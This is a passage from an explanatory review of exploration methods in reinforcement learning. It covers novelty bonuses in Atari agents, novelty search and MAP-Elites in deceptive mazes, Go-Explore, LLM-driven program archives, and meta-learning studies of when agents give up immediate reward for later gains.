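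The keys are an exception. The first level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works only once. The last room is behind two doors. To reach it, the agent has to leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that RND did not give the agent enough incentive to save its keys, and that the agent only rarely found this strategy by chance. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms but only occasionally finished the level.

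At the point where *Montezuma's Revenge* most clearly requires giving up points now for more later, the agent usually took the points. The discount factors suggest one reason. The bonus had a discount factor of 0.99, so if the last room were 500 steps away, a bonus for reaching it would keep only 0.7 per cent of its weight. Task reward had a factor of 0.999 and would keep 61 per cent at the same distance, but the agent can't plan for a task reward it has not yet found.

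### Never Give Up and Agent57

Never Give Up, an agent that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2020, trains a single network to act as 32 policies with different bonus weights and discount factors. One policy has no bonus and a discount factor of 0.997. The others have bonus weights of up to 0.3, with discount factors falling to 0.99 for the most exploratory. All 32 learn from shared experience, so the policy without a bonus can learn to collect rewards that the exploring policies found.

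Never Give Up's result in *Pitfall!* is better evidence of a sacrifice than the scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In *Pitfall!*, the treasures are far apart, and an agent loses points when it runs into hazards but can keep a score of zero by avoiding them. Neither of Burda and colleagues' agents found any positive reward there, while Never Give Up averaged about 8,400 points. Its exploring policies had to risk penalties to find the treasures, although the penalties were small compared with the treasures.

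Agent57 adds a controller that chooses which policy plays next, favouring those whose recent games earned the most task reward. It was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in the usual collection, after nearly 80 billion frames of experience. The settings the controller chose most often differed between games and changed during training, so no single weighting of future reward and novelty was best. An agent may need to explore heavily until it finds a source of reward, and then use a high discount factor and no novelty bonus to exploit it.

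The controller rates each policy only by its score in the games it plays, so a policy that loses points while collecting experience that later helps the others gets no credit for that experience. Agent57 therefore chooses well among preset degrees of exploration without estimating the value of that exploration.

### The same learner with different bonuses

A complete system's high score doesn't show how much the bonus contributed. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested this by keeping the learning algorithm fixed and changing only the bonus. They used Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and trained every agent on 200 million frames with a discount factor of 0.99.

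The bonuses helped in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but newer methods such as RND did no better than the older pseudo-count method, which reached about 5,000 points. On five of six hard-exploration games, the bonus methods scored about the same as ε-greedy, which just takes an occasional random action, and in *Gravitar* ε-greedy scored much higher. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that earlier progress on some of these games may have come from learning algorithms that are better at working out which actions led to a reward.

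They also tested games where reward is easy to find, such as *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*. RND and the prediction-error bonus matched ε-greedy on these games, while pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy on all of them except *Seaquest*. The agents with pseudo-counts gave up some easily available task reward for novelty and had not made up the loss by the end of training.

Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned the bonuses only on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the weights may be too high for easier games. They also used RND's bonus formula without Burda and colleagues' other techniques, and trained on about a tenth as many frames. Their results therefore do not contradict the score of 8,152, but they suggest that the formula was only part of the reason for it.

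In 2026, Wahab and colleagues compared VBE, RND and two other methods on six Atari games, with three runs of 25 million steps each. RND was slightly ahead of VBE in *Pitfall!*, and it led early in *Gravitar* but later lost that lead. None of the four methods did well in *Private Eye*. These runs were far too short to compare with those of 2018 or 2020, so they do not show whether newer bonuses would do better at full scale.

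### Leaving a reward the agent already has

A stricter test offers the agent a small reward that is easy to find and a larger one further away. In River Swim, the agent swims in a river with a current. In Wahab and colleagues' version, it earns 0.005 per step by staying downstream and 1 per step if it reaches the top. They measured all the reward collected during learning, so any reward the agent missed while exploring lowered its total. VBE did best, and RND, which had failed in Deep Sea, was competitive.

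So at least some agents with a bonus will leave a small known reward and later earn more than they gave up. It is unclear how much of this the bonus explains, because every agent in the comparison had some incentive to explore. Wahab and colleagues noticed that the usual version of the problem gives some agents an accidental advantage. Untrained networks often give higher values to larger inputs, and upstream positions usually have larger numbers, so an agent may tend to swim upstream before it has learned anything. They reversed the numbering to remove this effect.

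Schäfer and colleagues built a task, Hallway, in which seeking novelty can lead the agent away from the goal. The agent walks right along a corridor to a goal, earns 1 on reaching it, and earns another 1 for every ten steps it stays there. It loses 0.01 for each step it stays or moves right. In some versions, the corridor continues beyond the goal, with new cells but no further reward.

In a corridor with ten cells leading to the goal and ten beyond it, a count bonus raised A2C's average return from 0.49 to 0.85. An agent earns exactly 0.85 by walking to the goal and then stepping back and forth beside it until the episode ends, and Schäfer and colleagues saw most of their agents do this. Staying at the goal for another ten steps would have lost them 0.1 and earned them 1, but they seldom discovered this. The bonus helped the agents find the goal but did not lead them to accept a small loss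 for a larger reward.

In a corridor with 30 cells before the goal and 30 after it, the count bonus lowered the average return from 0.42 to −0.06. The bonus also hurt performance when the corridor was 30 cells long and ended at the goal, so wandering past the goal cannot fully explain the harm. The results depended heavily on the weight of the bonus, and agents learned nothing useful when that weight was too high or too low.

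### Changing what exploration costs

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, from August 2026, varies the penalty for exploring but keeps the rest of the task the same. In its MysteryPath task, the agent must follow an invisible path across a grid. Stepping off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same until the episode ends, so an agent with a good memory can work it out by trial and error. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps.

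The study compares two episodic bonuses, E3B and NovelD, across six network designs, with ten runs per combination. The next table gives success rates for GatedDeltaNet, one of the two designs that gained most from the bonuses.

| Task reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Goal, with a cost of 1/128 per fall | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Goal, with a small reward for revisiting known tiles | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
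| Goal, with a reward for progress along the path | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

The penalty for falling does not change the best policy, since an agent that knows the path never falls. But without a bonus, the penalty stopped every design from learning the path. The agents stayed on tiles they knew to be safe until time ran out. The study lists when runs first reached the goal for two of the designs. In those runs, no agent without a bonus reached it in 20 million steps, while every agent with a bonus reached it within the first 10,000 steps.

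The bonus can work without outweighing the penalty for falling. NovelD's bonus per step was only 0.3 times that penalty, yet it worked as well as E3B's, which was about 2.6 times the penalty. The study concludes that the bonus keeps the agent trying things long enough to reach the goal, after which it can learn from the task reward. With E3B, GatedDeltaNet agents fell about seven times per episode, which lost them 0.055 in reward, and succeeded 63 per cent of the time in these runs. Their average gain was about eleven times that loss.

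Rewarding the agent for revisiting known tiles comes closest to the choice between a room with a steady reward and an unopened door. The agent can earn at most 0.1 per episode from revisits, compared with 1 for reaching the goal. Without a bonus, the agents with memory reached the goal in 2 to 7 per cent of episodes. With either bonus, GatedDeltaNet agents gave up the steady reward and reached the goal in more than half of episodes.

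The agents gave up a known payoff and got more in return, but this does not mean they had become more patient. If the bonuses were about as large as in the version with costs, NovelD's bonus per step was roughly three times the payoff for revisiting a tile, and E3B's was about 26 times. An agent that cared only about the immediate payoff would then have left the familiar tiles too.

A bonus can also make an agent less successful. When the task already rewarded progress along the path, E3B lowered the success rate of four of the five designs with memory. RetNet's fell from 75 to 61 per cent. NovelD did less harm, and helped GatedDeltaNet. An agent without memory succeeded in at most 6 per cent of episodes in every version, with or without a bonus, because it could not use information from its earlier falls. In the version that rewarded only the goal, E3B reduced this agent's success rate from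 6 per cent to almost zero.

### After the bonus has gone

Discoveries an agent makes through a bonus can remain useful without the bonus. Besides ordinary agents, Schäfer and colleagues trained pairs of policies. One policy explores with a bonus, and the other learns from the experience it collects but counts only task reward. In one Deep Sea experiment, they trained the exploring policy on the bonus alone. It never achieved high returns, but the other policy learned from its data to walk to the treasure. Never Give Up relies on the same effect when its policy without a bonus learns from the policies that have one.

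The second policy accepts the small penalties along the diagonal because it has learned that treasure lies at the end. This shows that it will give up points now for a reward it knows about, but does not show that it would explore somewhere new. Deep Sea is also a poor test of that, because the action that moves the agent right varies at random from cell to cell, so a policy that has memorised one grid has learned little that would help it in another.

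MysteryPath is more informative because each episode has a new path, so even a trained agent has to explore, accept some falls and remember what they revealed. Agents trained with a bonus did this successfully on new paths when tested with their policies fixed. But the bonus was present throughout training, and the study does not report whether the agents would keep exploring after further training on task reward alone. They probably would in the version with penalties, where a few falls lose little reward and lead to a much larger one, but then the task reward would be sustaining the exploration.

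In *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021) made the most direct attempt to transfer exploration to new environments. They first trained agents in several environments without any task, rewarding them for rare states and for rare changes to their surroundings, such as an opened door. They then placed the agents in new environments with a task reward but no bonus for rarity. The agents kept their learned preferences for exploring, and the researchers added to these a second set trained on the task reward. These agents explored the new environments more effectively than agents that started from scratch.

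A habit of exploring can therefore carry over to unfamiliar places. But Parisi and colleagues froze the original preferences, so the agents could not unlearn them when the bonus stopped. The tasks also had sparse rewards, so the agents seldom had to choose between exploring and collecting a reward they already knew how to get.

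## Does searching for new behaviour find strategies that searching for reward misses?

An evolutionary search can select for novelty without rewarding agents for it as they act. The program creates many policies, runs each for an episode, and copies some with small random changes, called mutations. Usually it copies the policies with the highest scores. If it instead copies those that behaved most unusually, a low-scoring policy can still have descendants, and one of them may do better than anything a search for high scores would have found.

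Searching for new behaviour matters most in deceptive problems, where following the reward leads away from the best solution. Segal and Sipper (2022), in *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution*, give the example of getting to the 100th floor. Climbing the stairs brings immediate progress, while waiting for the elevator brings none for several minutes, so a learner that follows the reward takes the stairs.

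### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, set out a method that ignores the task's objective, except to check whether a policy has achieved it. Novelty search repeats four steps:

1. Run each policy and record its behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers summarising what it did. For a robot in a maze, this can be the coordinates of the place where it ends up.
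2. Compare that descriptor with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier policies. The policy's novelty is its mean distance to the k nearest of them.
3. Add the policy to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
4. Copy and mutate the most novel policies to make the next generation.

In symbols, the novelty of a policy with descriptor x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

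where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest descriptors. Suppose k = 3 and one robot stops in a crowded dead end, 1, 1 and 2 cm from the nearest earlier stopping points. Its novelty is 1.3. Another stops in an empty corridor, 10, 12 and 14 cm from its nearest neighbours, and has a novelty of 12. The second robot gets the descendants, even if the corridor leads away from the goal. Once enough of them have stopped in the corridor, the distances there shrink and the search moves on.

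Lehman and Stanley argue that searching for new behaviour doesn't amount to trying everything, which would take far too long, because many different neural networks produce the same behaviour and a robot can end up in only a limited number of places. They ran novelty search with NEAT, an evolutionary method that starts with small networks and gradually adds to them, so simple behaviours tend to come first. A two-legged robot begins by falling over. Once the search has found a few ways to fall, the robot can do something new only by staying up longer, and eventually it has to walk.

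### Deceptive mazes

In Lehman and Stanley's main test, a simulated wheeled robot had to reach a goal in a maze within a fixed time. It had six sensors for the distance to nearby walls and four for the direction of the goal. Objective-based search selected robots by how close to the goal they finished. The test used two mazes, both with dead ends near the goal, and in the harder one a search had to pass through policies with much lower scores before it could find one that succeeded. Novelty search produced successful robots in significantly fewer trials than objective-based search did. In a second experiment, with a simulated two-legged robot, its controllers also walked significantly further.

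In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*, Herel, Zogatova and colleagues (2022) repeated the maze test with a simpler evolutionary method and a different kind of network. They used 250 robots per generation and up to 1,200 generations, and added a third maze that combined the difficulties of the first two. The table shows how many of 50 runs reached the goal.

| Maze | Selection for closeness to the goal | Novelty search | Sugar Search |
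|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Hard | 0 | 23 | 35 |
| Super-hard | 0 | 14 | 24 |

On the medium maze, selecting for closeness also worked, but it took 17.6 generations on average, compared with 10.4 for novelty search. On the hard maze, selecting for closeness never worked, though novelty search failed in more than half of its runs.

Sugar Search, Herel and colleagues' own method, scatters small rewards at random over the maze and gives each one only to the first robot that reaches it. Robots earn nothing for going where others have already been, so the population spreads out without an archive or distance calculations. The method still requires each robot's position.

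A maze robot of this kind needs only a small network, but *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested the same problem on networks with more than four million parameters, which saw the maze from above as an 84 × 84 pixel image. It compared a genetic algorithm that selected for reward with the same algorithm selecting for novelty, using the robot's final position as the descriptor. The experiment used populations of about 20,000 and ten runs. The novelty version explored the whole map and found the goal, while the reward version got stuck in a dead end.

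Three other methods that pursued reward also failed. DQN ended up in the same dead end as the genetic algorithm. A2C got stuck elsewhere, for reasons Such and colleagues could not identify. Evolution strategies (ES), which uses many slightly altered copies of a policy to estimate how to improve it, mostly failed for a reason unrelated to deception. It stayed near an earlier trap in eight of ten runs, apparently because it could not reliably get through a narrow passage. DQN and A2C had no novelty bonus, and Such and colleagues acknowledge that they might have matched novelty search if exploration methods had been added. The experiment therefore shows that novelty search can solve a problem on which these reward-seeking methods fail, but it doesn't compare novelty search with the bonuses for single agents.

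### Mixing novelty with reward

Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much weight to give reward relative to novelty. They compared ordinary evolution strategies (ES) with three variants. NS-ES uses only novelty. NSR-ES weights novelty and reward equally, after converting both to ranks so that differences in scale don't let one dominate. NSRA-ES starts with only reward, shifts weight towards novelty when the score stops improving, and shifts it back when the score rises again. Each variant developed several policies in parallel and measured their novelty against one shared archive.

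In one task, a simulated humanoid earned reward for the distance it travelled in one direction, with a three-sided enclosure a short way ahead of its starting point. Humanoids trained with ordinary ES walked into the enclosure and stayed there in every run. Those trained with NS-ES got around it but made slow progress because they explored in all directions. NSR-ES did better than either, and NSRA-ES did best. With NSRA-ES, the humanoid walked into the enclosure at first, and the algorithm then gave more weight to novelty until the humanoid got out.

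Without the enclosure, ES beat both NS-ES and NSR-ES. NS-ES ignored the reward but still learned to walk consistently, since a robot has to move to finish in new places.

Conti and colleagues also tried 12 Atari games. These are some of the median scores over five runs.

| Game | ES | NS-ES | NSR-ES | NSRA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seaquest* | 960 | 1,045 | 2,330 | 960 |
| *Frostbite* | 367 | 250 | 2,979 | 3,785 |
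| *Alien* | 3,284 | 1,125 | 2,186 | 4,846 |
| *Zaxxon* | 9,885 | 1,762 | 6,723 | 7,303 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doing well in *Seaquest* requires giving up immediate reward. The player controls a submarine that scores by shooting but has to come up for air, and it scores nothing on the way. Ordinary ES learned to go to the bottom, shoot fish and never surface. NS-ES learned to surface in all five runs, and NSR-ES learned both to surface and to shoot well, which more than doubled ordinary ES's score. NSRA-ES stayed at the bottom because it adjusted its weights too slowly. When Conti and colleagues let it adjust every 10 generations instead of every 50, it did as well as NSR-ES.

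ES judged each policy by its total score for the whole episode, so a point at the end counted as much as one at the start. Its failure here therefore did not come from undervaluing later reward. It more likely failed because it improves a policy through small changes, and few small changes turn a submarine that never surfaces into one that surfaces and then keeps scoring, however much weight later reward is given.

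The descriptor may also partly explain the result. It consisted of the contents of the game's memory at every time step, and Conti and colleagues note that this gave longer games higher novelty. A submarine that surfaces survives longer, so the novelty measure may have rewarded surfacing fairly directly.

NSR-ES beat ES on all five games in which ES had got stuck, but on none of the others. NSRA-ES, which rewards novelty only when progress stops, beat ES on eight of the 12 games.

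### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity algorithms look for a collection of solutions that behave differently, each as good as possible for its kind of behaviour. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, is the best known. It divides the space of behaviours into a grid of cells, and each cell holds only the best solution found so far with that kind of behaviour. The program repeatedly picks a solution from the grid, mutates it, tests the result and works out which cell it belongs to. It stores the new solution if that cell is empty or if the new solution scores higher than the one already there.

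In this invented example, two descriptors divide a walking robot's behaviour into four cells. They are whether it bends its knees and whether it takes short or long steps. The score is the distance in metres the robot covers before falling.

| Event | Straight, short | Straight, long | Bent, short | Bent, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first gait is a stiff shuffle | 2.0 | – | – | – |
| A mutant bends its knees and soon falls | 2.0 | – | 0.4 | – |
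| A mutant of the shuffle goes slightly further | 2.3 | – | 0.4 | – |
| A mutant of the bent-knee gait balances better | 2.3 | – | 0.7 | – |
| One of its mutants takes longer steps | 2.3 | – | 0.7 | 6.0 |

MAP-Elites keeps the bent-knee robot, which scored 0.4 metres, because nothing else occupies its cell. Two mutations later, that robot leads to the best gait. A search that kept only the best gait would have thrown it out.

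If each mutation has a one-in-ten chance of changing the knees and, independently, the same chance of changing the steps, a search that always mutates the best gait takes 100 attempts on average, because it has to get both changes at once. A search that picks its parents at random from the occupied cells needs about 22. The gap grows quickly as more changes are needed in a row. But on a problem where each small change improves the score, the attempts spent on mutating bad gaits would be wasted.

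The other early quality-diversity method, novelty search with local competition, doesn't use a grid. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2018) describes it as selecting policies for their novelty and for how many of their nearest neighbours in behaviour they outscore. A slow crawler can therefore survive by outscoring other crawlers, even if runners score higher.

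A varied collection of behaviours can also be useful in itself. Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals", a 2015 *Nature* cover article, describes a walking robot with a broken front leg. The robot has a six-dimensional grid of gaits from earlier simulations, each with its expected performance. It tries a promising gait, and if that fails, it updates its performance estimates and tries a very different one from another part of the grid.

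### Getting back to the frontier

An archive can also help a single agent explore a game. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber AI Labs introduced Go-Explore in 2019 to address a failure of novelty bonuses that they called detachment. This happens when an agent uses up the bonus along a route and then fails to return to the frontier.

For example, suppose two long corridors lead from a hall, and each new cell gives a bonus of 1 on the first visit only. The agent goes four cells into the left corridor, then happens to try the right one and explores it to the end. The fifth cell on the left still has its bonus, so with γ = 0.9 the trip from the hall is worth at least 0.66. But an ordinary learner has no estimate for a cell it has never entered, and the four cells on the way no longer give a bonus. Its network has also trained for a long time on the right corridor and may have lost what it learned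 about the left one.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached and how to get back to each. On Atari games, it shrinks each screen to a coarse image and treats screens with the same coarse image as one cell. It picks a cell from the archive, favouring those it has rarely picked, and returns there by restoring a saved state of the game. It then explores from that cell, and it can use random actions because it is already at the edge of what it has explored. It adds any new cells to the archive, and replaces the stored route to an old cell when it finds a route with a higher score or fewer steps.

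This also avoids a problem that Ecoffet and colleagues called derailment. An agent that takes random actions on its way back to a distant place often fails to get there.

Afterwards, a separate training stage turns the best stored routes into a policy that can play without restoring saved states. The 2019 version averaged over 43,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with RND's 8,152. The two scores are not directly comparable, because RND's agent always had to play from the start. Few tasks outside simulation let an agent restore an earlier state, and a later version instead trained a policy to travel back to the stored cells.

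### A patient search and a patient agent

All these methods accept low scores during the search for a chance of higher scores later. The agents they produce don't necessarily give up immediate reward for later reward.

A robot that drives into an empty corridor and stops there gets a low score and nothing more. The robot that reaches the goal many generations later has a different policy, so the search as a whole loses reward and later regains it, but no single agent does both.

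The search can do this even with agents that look only one step ahead. Suppose each policy in the room that gives 1 unit per step is a fixed ranking of objects, and the agent moves towards the nearby object it ranks highest. A mutation that puts doors at the top of the ranking makes the agent open the door. Novelty search keeps this policy because it ends up somewhere new, and if the place behind the door gives 3 units per step, a search that also counts reward will keep its descendants there. The final agent has no discount factor and no estimate of what lies behind other doors.

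Some of the agents give up immediate reward for more later. The *Seaquest* player stops shooting and surfaces, then scores more than it would have by staying at the bottom. But it may have learned only when to surface in this one game. The image-based maze is the same in every episode, so the policy that gets past the dead end may have learned a single route. Its success there gives no reason to expect that it would avoid a tempting dead end in another maze.

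Of the three possible causes of exploration, novelty search uses a reward for novelty, which the program applies when choosing which policies to copy. Neither novelty search nor MAP-Elites estimates how likely a strange policy is to lead to something better, so neither calculates the value of information. MAP-Elites keeps the bent-knee gait because its cell is empty, and would also keep a useless gait if that gait's cell were empty.

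Designers can benefit when the trade-off between immediate reward and exploration is handled by the search procedure rather than the policy. Once the search ends, they can keep the highest-scoring policy and discard the archive. That policy's estimates of what actions are worth include no bonus, so further training doesn't have to correct for one.

### When novelty is a poor guide

Novelty search depends on the range of possible behaviours being limited. In an open field, for example, a robot can always finish somewhere new by going further away. Gravina and colleagues say that diversity alone is not enough when the space of behaviours is unbounded or the measure of diversity is unrelated to the desired behaviour. The student project *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty* tested mazes without outer walls and found that combining novelty with the objective was more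 efficient than using either alone.

In another student project, *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, selecting for the objective beat novelty search by a wide margin in every experiment with a walking robot. This is much weaker evidence than Lehman and Stanley's, but it suggests their walking result may depend on the details of the task.

Adding more detail to the descriptor soon makes the space too large. A grid with five levels for each feature has 25 cells with two features, but 15,625 with six. Herel and colleagues mention this growth as a limit of MAP-Elites, and they also mention a later variant that fixes the number of regions in advance. If the descriptor has too little detail, different strategies fall into the same cell and the search discards all but one of them.

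One way to do without a descriptor is to select policies by the prediction error that Pathak and colleagues used as a bonus for single agents. Le Tolguenec, Rachelson and colleagues (2022) did this in *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search* and report that it beat MAP-Elites on maze and robot-control tasks with sparse reward.

Gravina and colleagues keep the descriptor but also select for surprise, which they define as a departure from the apparent trend of recent generations. Selecting for surprise can send a search back to places it has already visited, which plain novelty search discourages. Across 60 generated mazes, combining novelty, surprise and local competition was faster and more reliable than combining only novelty and local competition.

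Novelty search also does little to improve a solution it has found. Segal and Sipper tested this in a maze where heading straight for the exit led into an obstacle. At each step, the agent received a penalty proportional to its distance from the exit, so backing out of the obstacle increased the penalty at first. Novelty search soon found the exit but then hardly improved, because a faster route ends in the same place and so doesn't count as new.

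Their own algorithm divides each generation between descendants of the most novel policies and descendants of the highest-scoring ones. The share for novelty grows when the best score stops rising and shrinks when the score rises again. Over 40 runs in this maze, the mixture took slightly longer than novelty search to find the exit, but ended with better solutions than novelty search or a search for reward alone. In a version of the maze with a fixed penalty for every step, the mixture learned faster than the search for reward, but its final solutions were no better.

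### Splitting the objective instead

Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, challenge the idea that solving deceptive problems requires measuring novelty. They divide the task's score into parts and select for the parts in random order.

One problem Boldi and colleagues study is the knight's tour, in which a chess knight has to visit each of the 64 squares exactly once. The score is the number of squares it visits before breaking a rule. This score is deceptive because a tour that covers 63 squares may have little in common with one that covers all 64. The researchers split the board into regions and count the squares visited in each one separately.

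Lexicase selection chooses a parent by first shuffling the list of regions. It keeps only the tours that did best in the first region, then the best of those in the second, and so on until one tour is left or the list runs out. It reshuffles the list for each parent. Suppose the board is divided into four regions, and tour A covers 16, 16, 8 and 0 squares in them, while tour B covers 4, 4, 4 and 16. A search for the highest total would always prefer A, by 40 to 28. Lexicase selection picks B whenever the fourth region comes first, which happens a quarter of the time.

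With the score split into 16 or 64 parts, this method found longer tours than MAP-Elites. In a deceptive maze, every version with more than one part reached the goal and found the best solution faster than MAP-Elites, while selection for the undivided score did not reach the goal. Splitting the maze score by time instead of by place worked about as well, so the method does not depend on knowing which locations matter.

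MAP-Elites may have been at a disadvantage on the knight's tour because its descriptor, the square where the knight stopped, captures little of the rest of the tour. The study covers only a few tasks, with ten runs each. Boldi and colleagues also found that the way they split the score mattered much more when the aim was to cover a maze with varied solutions than when it was to solve a deceptive problem.

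Their method also preserves diversity, as they note, without measuring it. Tour B survives despite its low total score, much as the bent-knee gait survives in its cell. Together with Sugar Search, these results are good evidence that a search can work without an explicit measure of novelty. They also support the older idea behind novelty search, that a search must keep some policies with low total scores to get past a deceptive reward.

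### Archives of programs

Researchers have also used archives in searches where a language model writes the mutations. Joel Lehman and colleagues did this with MAP-Elites in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), and DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) kept a database of programs for a language model to modify. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) prompts a language model to improve earlier programs and scores the results with an automatic test. It stores them in a database that draws on MAP-Elites and on island models, in which several populations evolve mostly separately.

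DeepMind tested a version of AlphaEvolve that started from the same initial program every time. It did worse than the full system, which shows that building on earlier results helps, but not whether keeping weaker programs that differ from the best one also helps.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, offers a closer test. It is a coding agent that edits its own code but not the underlying language model. Each new version that can still edit code goes into an archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The program is more likely to pick parents with high scores and few descendants, but it can pick any version in the archive. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Some weaker versions were ancestors of much better ones.

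Zhang and colleagues compared this with a system that had no archive and always modified its latest version, which improved far less. This may be partly because it could not undo a bad edit, since every later version had to build on it. A search that always builds on its best version is a stricter comparison, because it can also discard bad edits. In the image-based maze, the genetic algorithm used by Such and colleagues carried its best policy over to every new generation and still got stuck.

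The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from Wenyi Wang and colleagues later in 2025, changes how the search picks parents. They found that a coding agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be, so their search rates each agent by the results of all its descendants. A weak agent with strong descendants can therefore rank above a strong agent whose descendants did badly. Unlike MAP-Elites, this search estimates what an agent may lead to before running more trials on it, which brings it closer to calculating the value of information.

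## Can agents learn to sacrifice early reward without being paid for novelty?

Even without a novelty bonus, task reward should teach an agent to explore first and collect reward afterwards, if the agent faces the same problem many times and its training counts the reward from every attempt. A discovery on the first attempt then raises the total, because the agent can use it in later attempts.

Meta-reinforcement learning trains agents this way. The program repeatedly picks a new environment, such as a new maze, and has the agent play several episodes in it. The agent remembers these episodes until it moves to the next environment. Over many mazes, it learns how to deal with unfamiliar ones instead of learning the layout of one. In the simplest version, RL² (2016), an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a network with memory to maximise total reward across the episodes in each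 environment.

### What exploring is worth

In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) show that agents trained without a novelty reward can fail to learn to sacrifice early reward, even on a very simple problem. Their agent has 100 pulls on a slot machine with ten arms. The first arm always pays 0.5. The payoffs of each other arm vary around its own average, which is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An untried arm therefore pays 0 on average, but the best of the nine pays about 1.5 per pull.

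Suppose for simplicity that each arm gives the same reward on every pull. An agent that tries each of the nine unknown arms once gives up 4.5 units of reward compared with pulling the sure arm. If it then stays with the best arm for the remaining 91 pulls, it earns about 135 in total, while an agent that only pulls the sure arm earns 50.

That calculation assumes the agent can use what it finds. Suppose that after trying the arms, it picks the best one only a fraction p of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine at random. Its total is then about 135p, which exceeds 50 only if p is above 0.37. An untrained network chooses roughly at random, so p is close to zero, and each pull away from the sure arm loses 0.5 on average.

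Training therefore teaches the agent to stop exploring before it has learned to exploit its discoveries. Once it pulls only the sure arm, it makes no discoveries to practise on, so p never rises. Norman and Clune argue that this can happen wherever exploring reduces immediate reward and increases later reward only if the agent reliably exploits what it finds. Giving more weight to later reward would not help, because an agent that can't use its discoveries still gets less reward overall by exploring.

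### The sure arm

The table gives the average total reward over 100 pulls. Thompson sampling and UCB are standard methods for this kind of problem. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each arm based on the results so far and pulls the arm with the highest draw, while UCB adds an allowance for uncertainty to each arm's estimated value. First-Explore is Norman and Clune's own method.

| Method | First arm always pays 0.5 | First arm always pays 0 |
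|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | 122.7 |
| UCB | 116.8 | 116.1 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 |

When the first arm always paid 0.5, four of the five RL² training runs produced an agent that pulled only that arm, for a total of exactly 50. The fifth must have averaged about 80. When the first arm paid nothing, RL² did about as well as UCB.

This comparison is good evidence for the proposed cause. Raising the first arm's payoff can only increase the reward available, yet it cut RL²'s total by more than half. Comparing RL² with First-Explore is less informative, because the two also differ in how they train their networks, and First-Explore did better in both versions.

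### Treasure rooms and mazes

In the second test, Dark Treasure Rooms, the agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid and observes only its own coordinates. Each room contains eight hidden objects worth between −4 and 2, with every value in that range equally likely. The agent has ten episodes of nine steps in the same room, and the objects reappear each episode.

An agent loses an average of 1 unit of reward by stepping on a new object. One object in three has a positive value, and these values average 1, so an agent that returns only to good objects gains an average of 1/3 in each later episode. Trying a new object therefore increases total reward on average only if more than three episodes remain. With nine left, the average net gain is −1 + 9/3 = 2, but this becomes a loss if the agent returns to a good object less than a third of the time.

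In the third test, Ray Maze, the agent uses 15 distance readings to find its way around walls. It can see three goals but not which are good. Each has a 30 per cent chance of being good, which gives a reward of 1, and otherwise gives −1. Only the first goal the agent reaches in an episode counts. Over four episodes, trying a goal in the first has an expected total reward of −0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 0.5, because the agent can return to a good goal in the other three. If that goal is bad, trying another in the second episode adds 0.2 on average, but a third attempt would lose 0.1. The best possible average total is therefore 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.64.

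Besides RL², Norman and Clune tested VariBAD, which trains a separate model to infer what kind of environment the agent is in, and HyperX, which adds a novelty bonus.

| Method | Treasure Rooms, objects worth −4 to 2 | Treasure Rooms, objects worth 0 to 2 | Ray Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 2.0 | 11.1 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 0.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | 0.2 | 9.6 | 0 |
| HyperX | −0.2 | 7.5 | 0.07 |

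In rooms with traps, the RL² and VariBAD agents learned to stand almost still. In the maze, they turned on the spot and never reached a goal. All three earlier methods did reasonably well in rooms without traps, where exploring brings immediate reward. Norman and Clune also tried a milder range of values, from about −2.8 to 2, where a little more than one return visit is enough to make up for the reward lost by trying a new object. First-Explore earned 4.4 there, but none of the others reached 1.

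An agent that explored perfectly in the first episode and then only exploited would earn at most 1.78, which is also below First-Explore's 2.0. First-Explore explored for two episodes before it began to exploit. Ray Maze has no version in which agents can explore without giving up immediate reward, so its results are weaker evidence that this sacrifice caused the other methods to fail.

### A novelty bonus that fades to zero

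HyperX directly tests whether a temporary novelty bonus can get an agent out of this trap. The bonus starts high and falls steadily to zero over training, so the final agent acts on task reward alone. Until then, the bonus should encourage the agent to move around the room and give it a chance to learn how to use what it finds.

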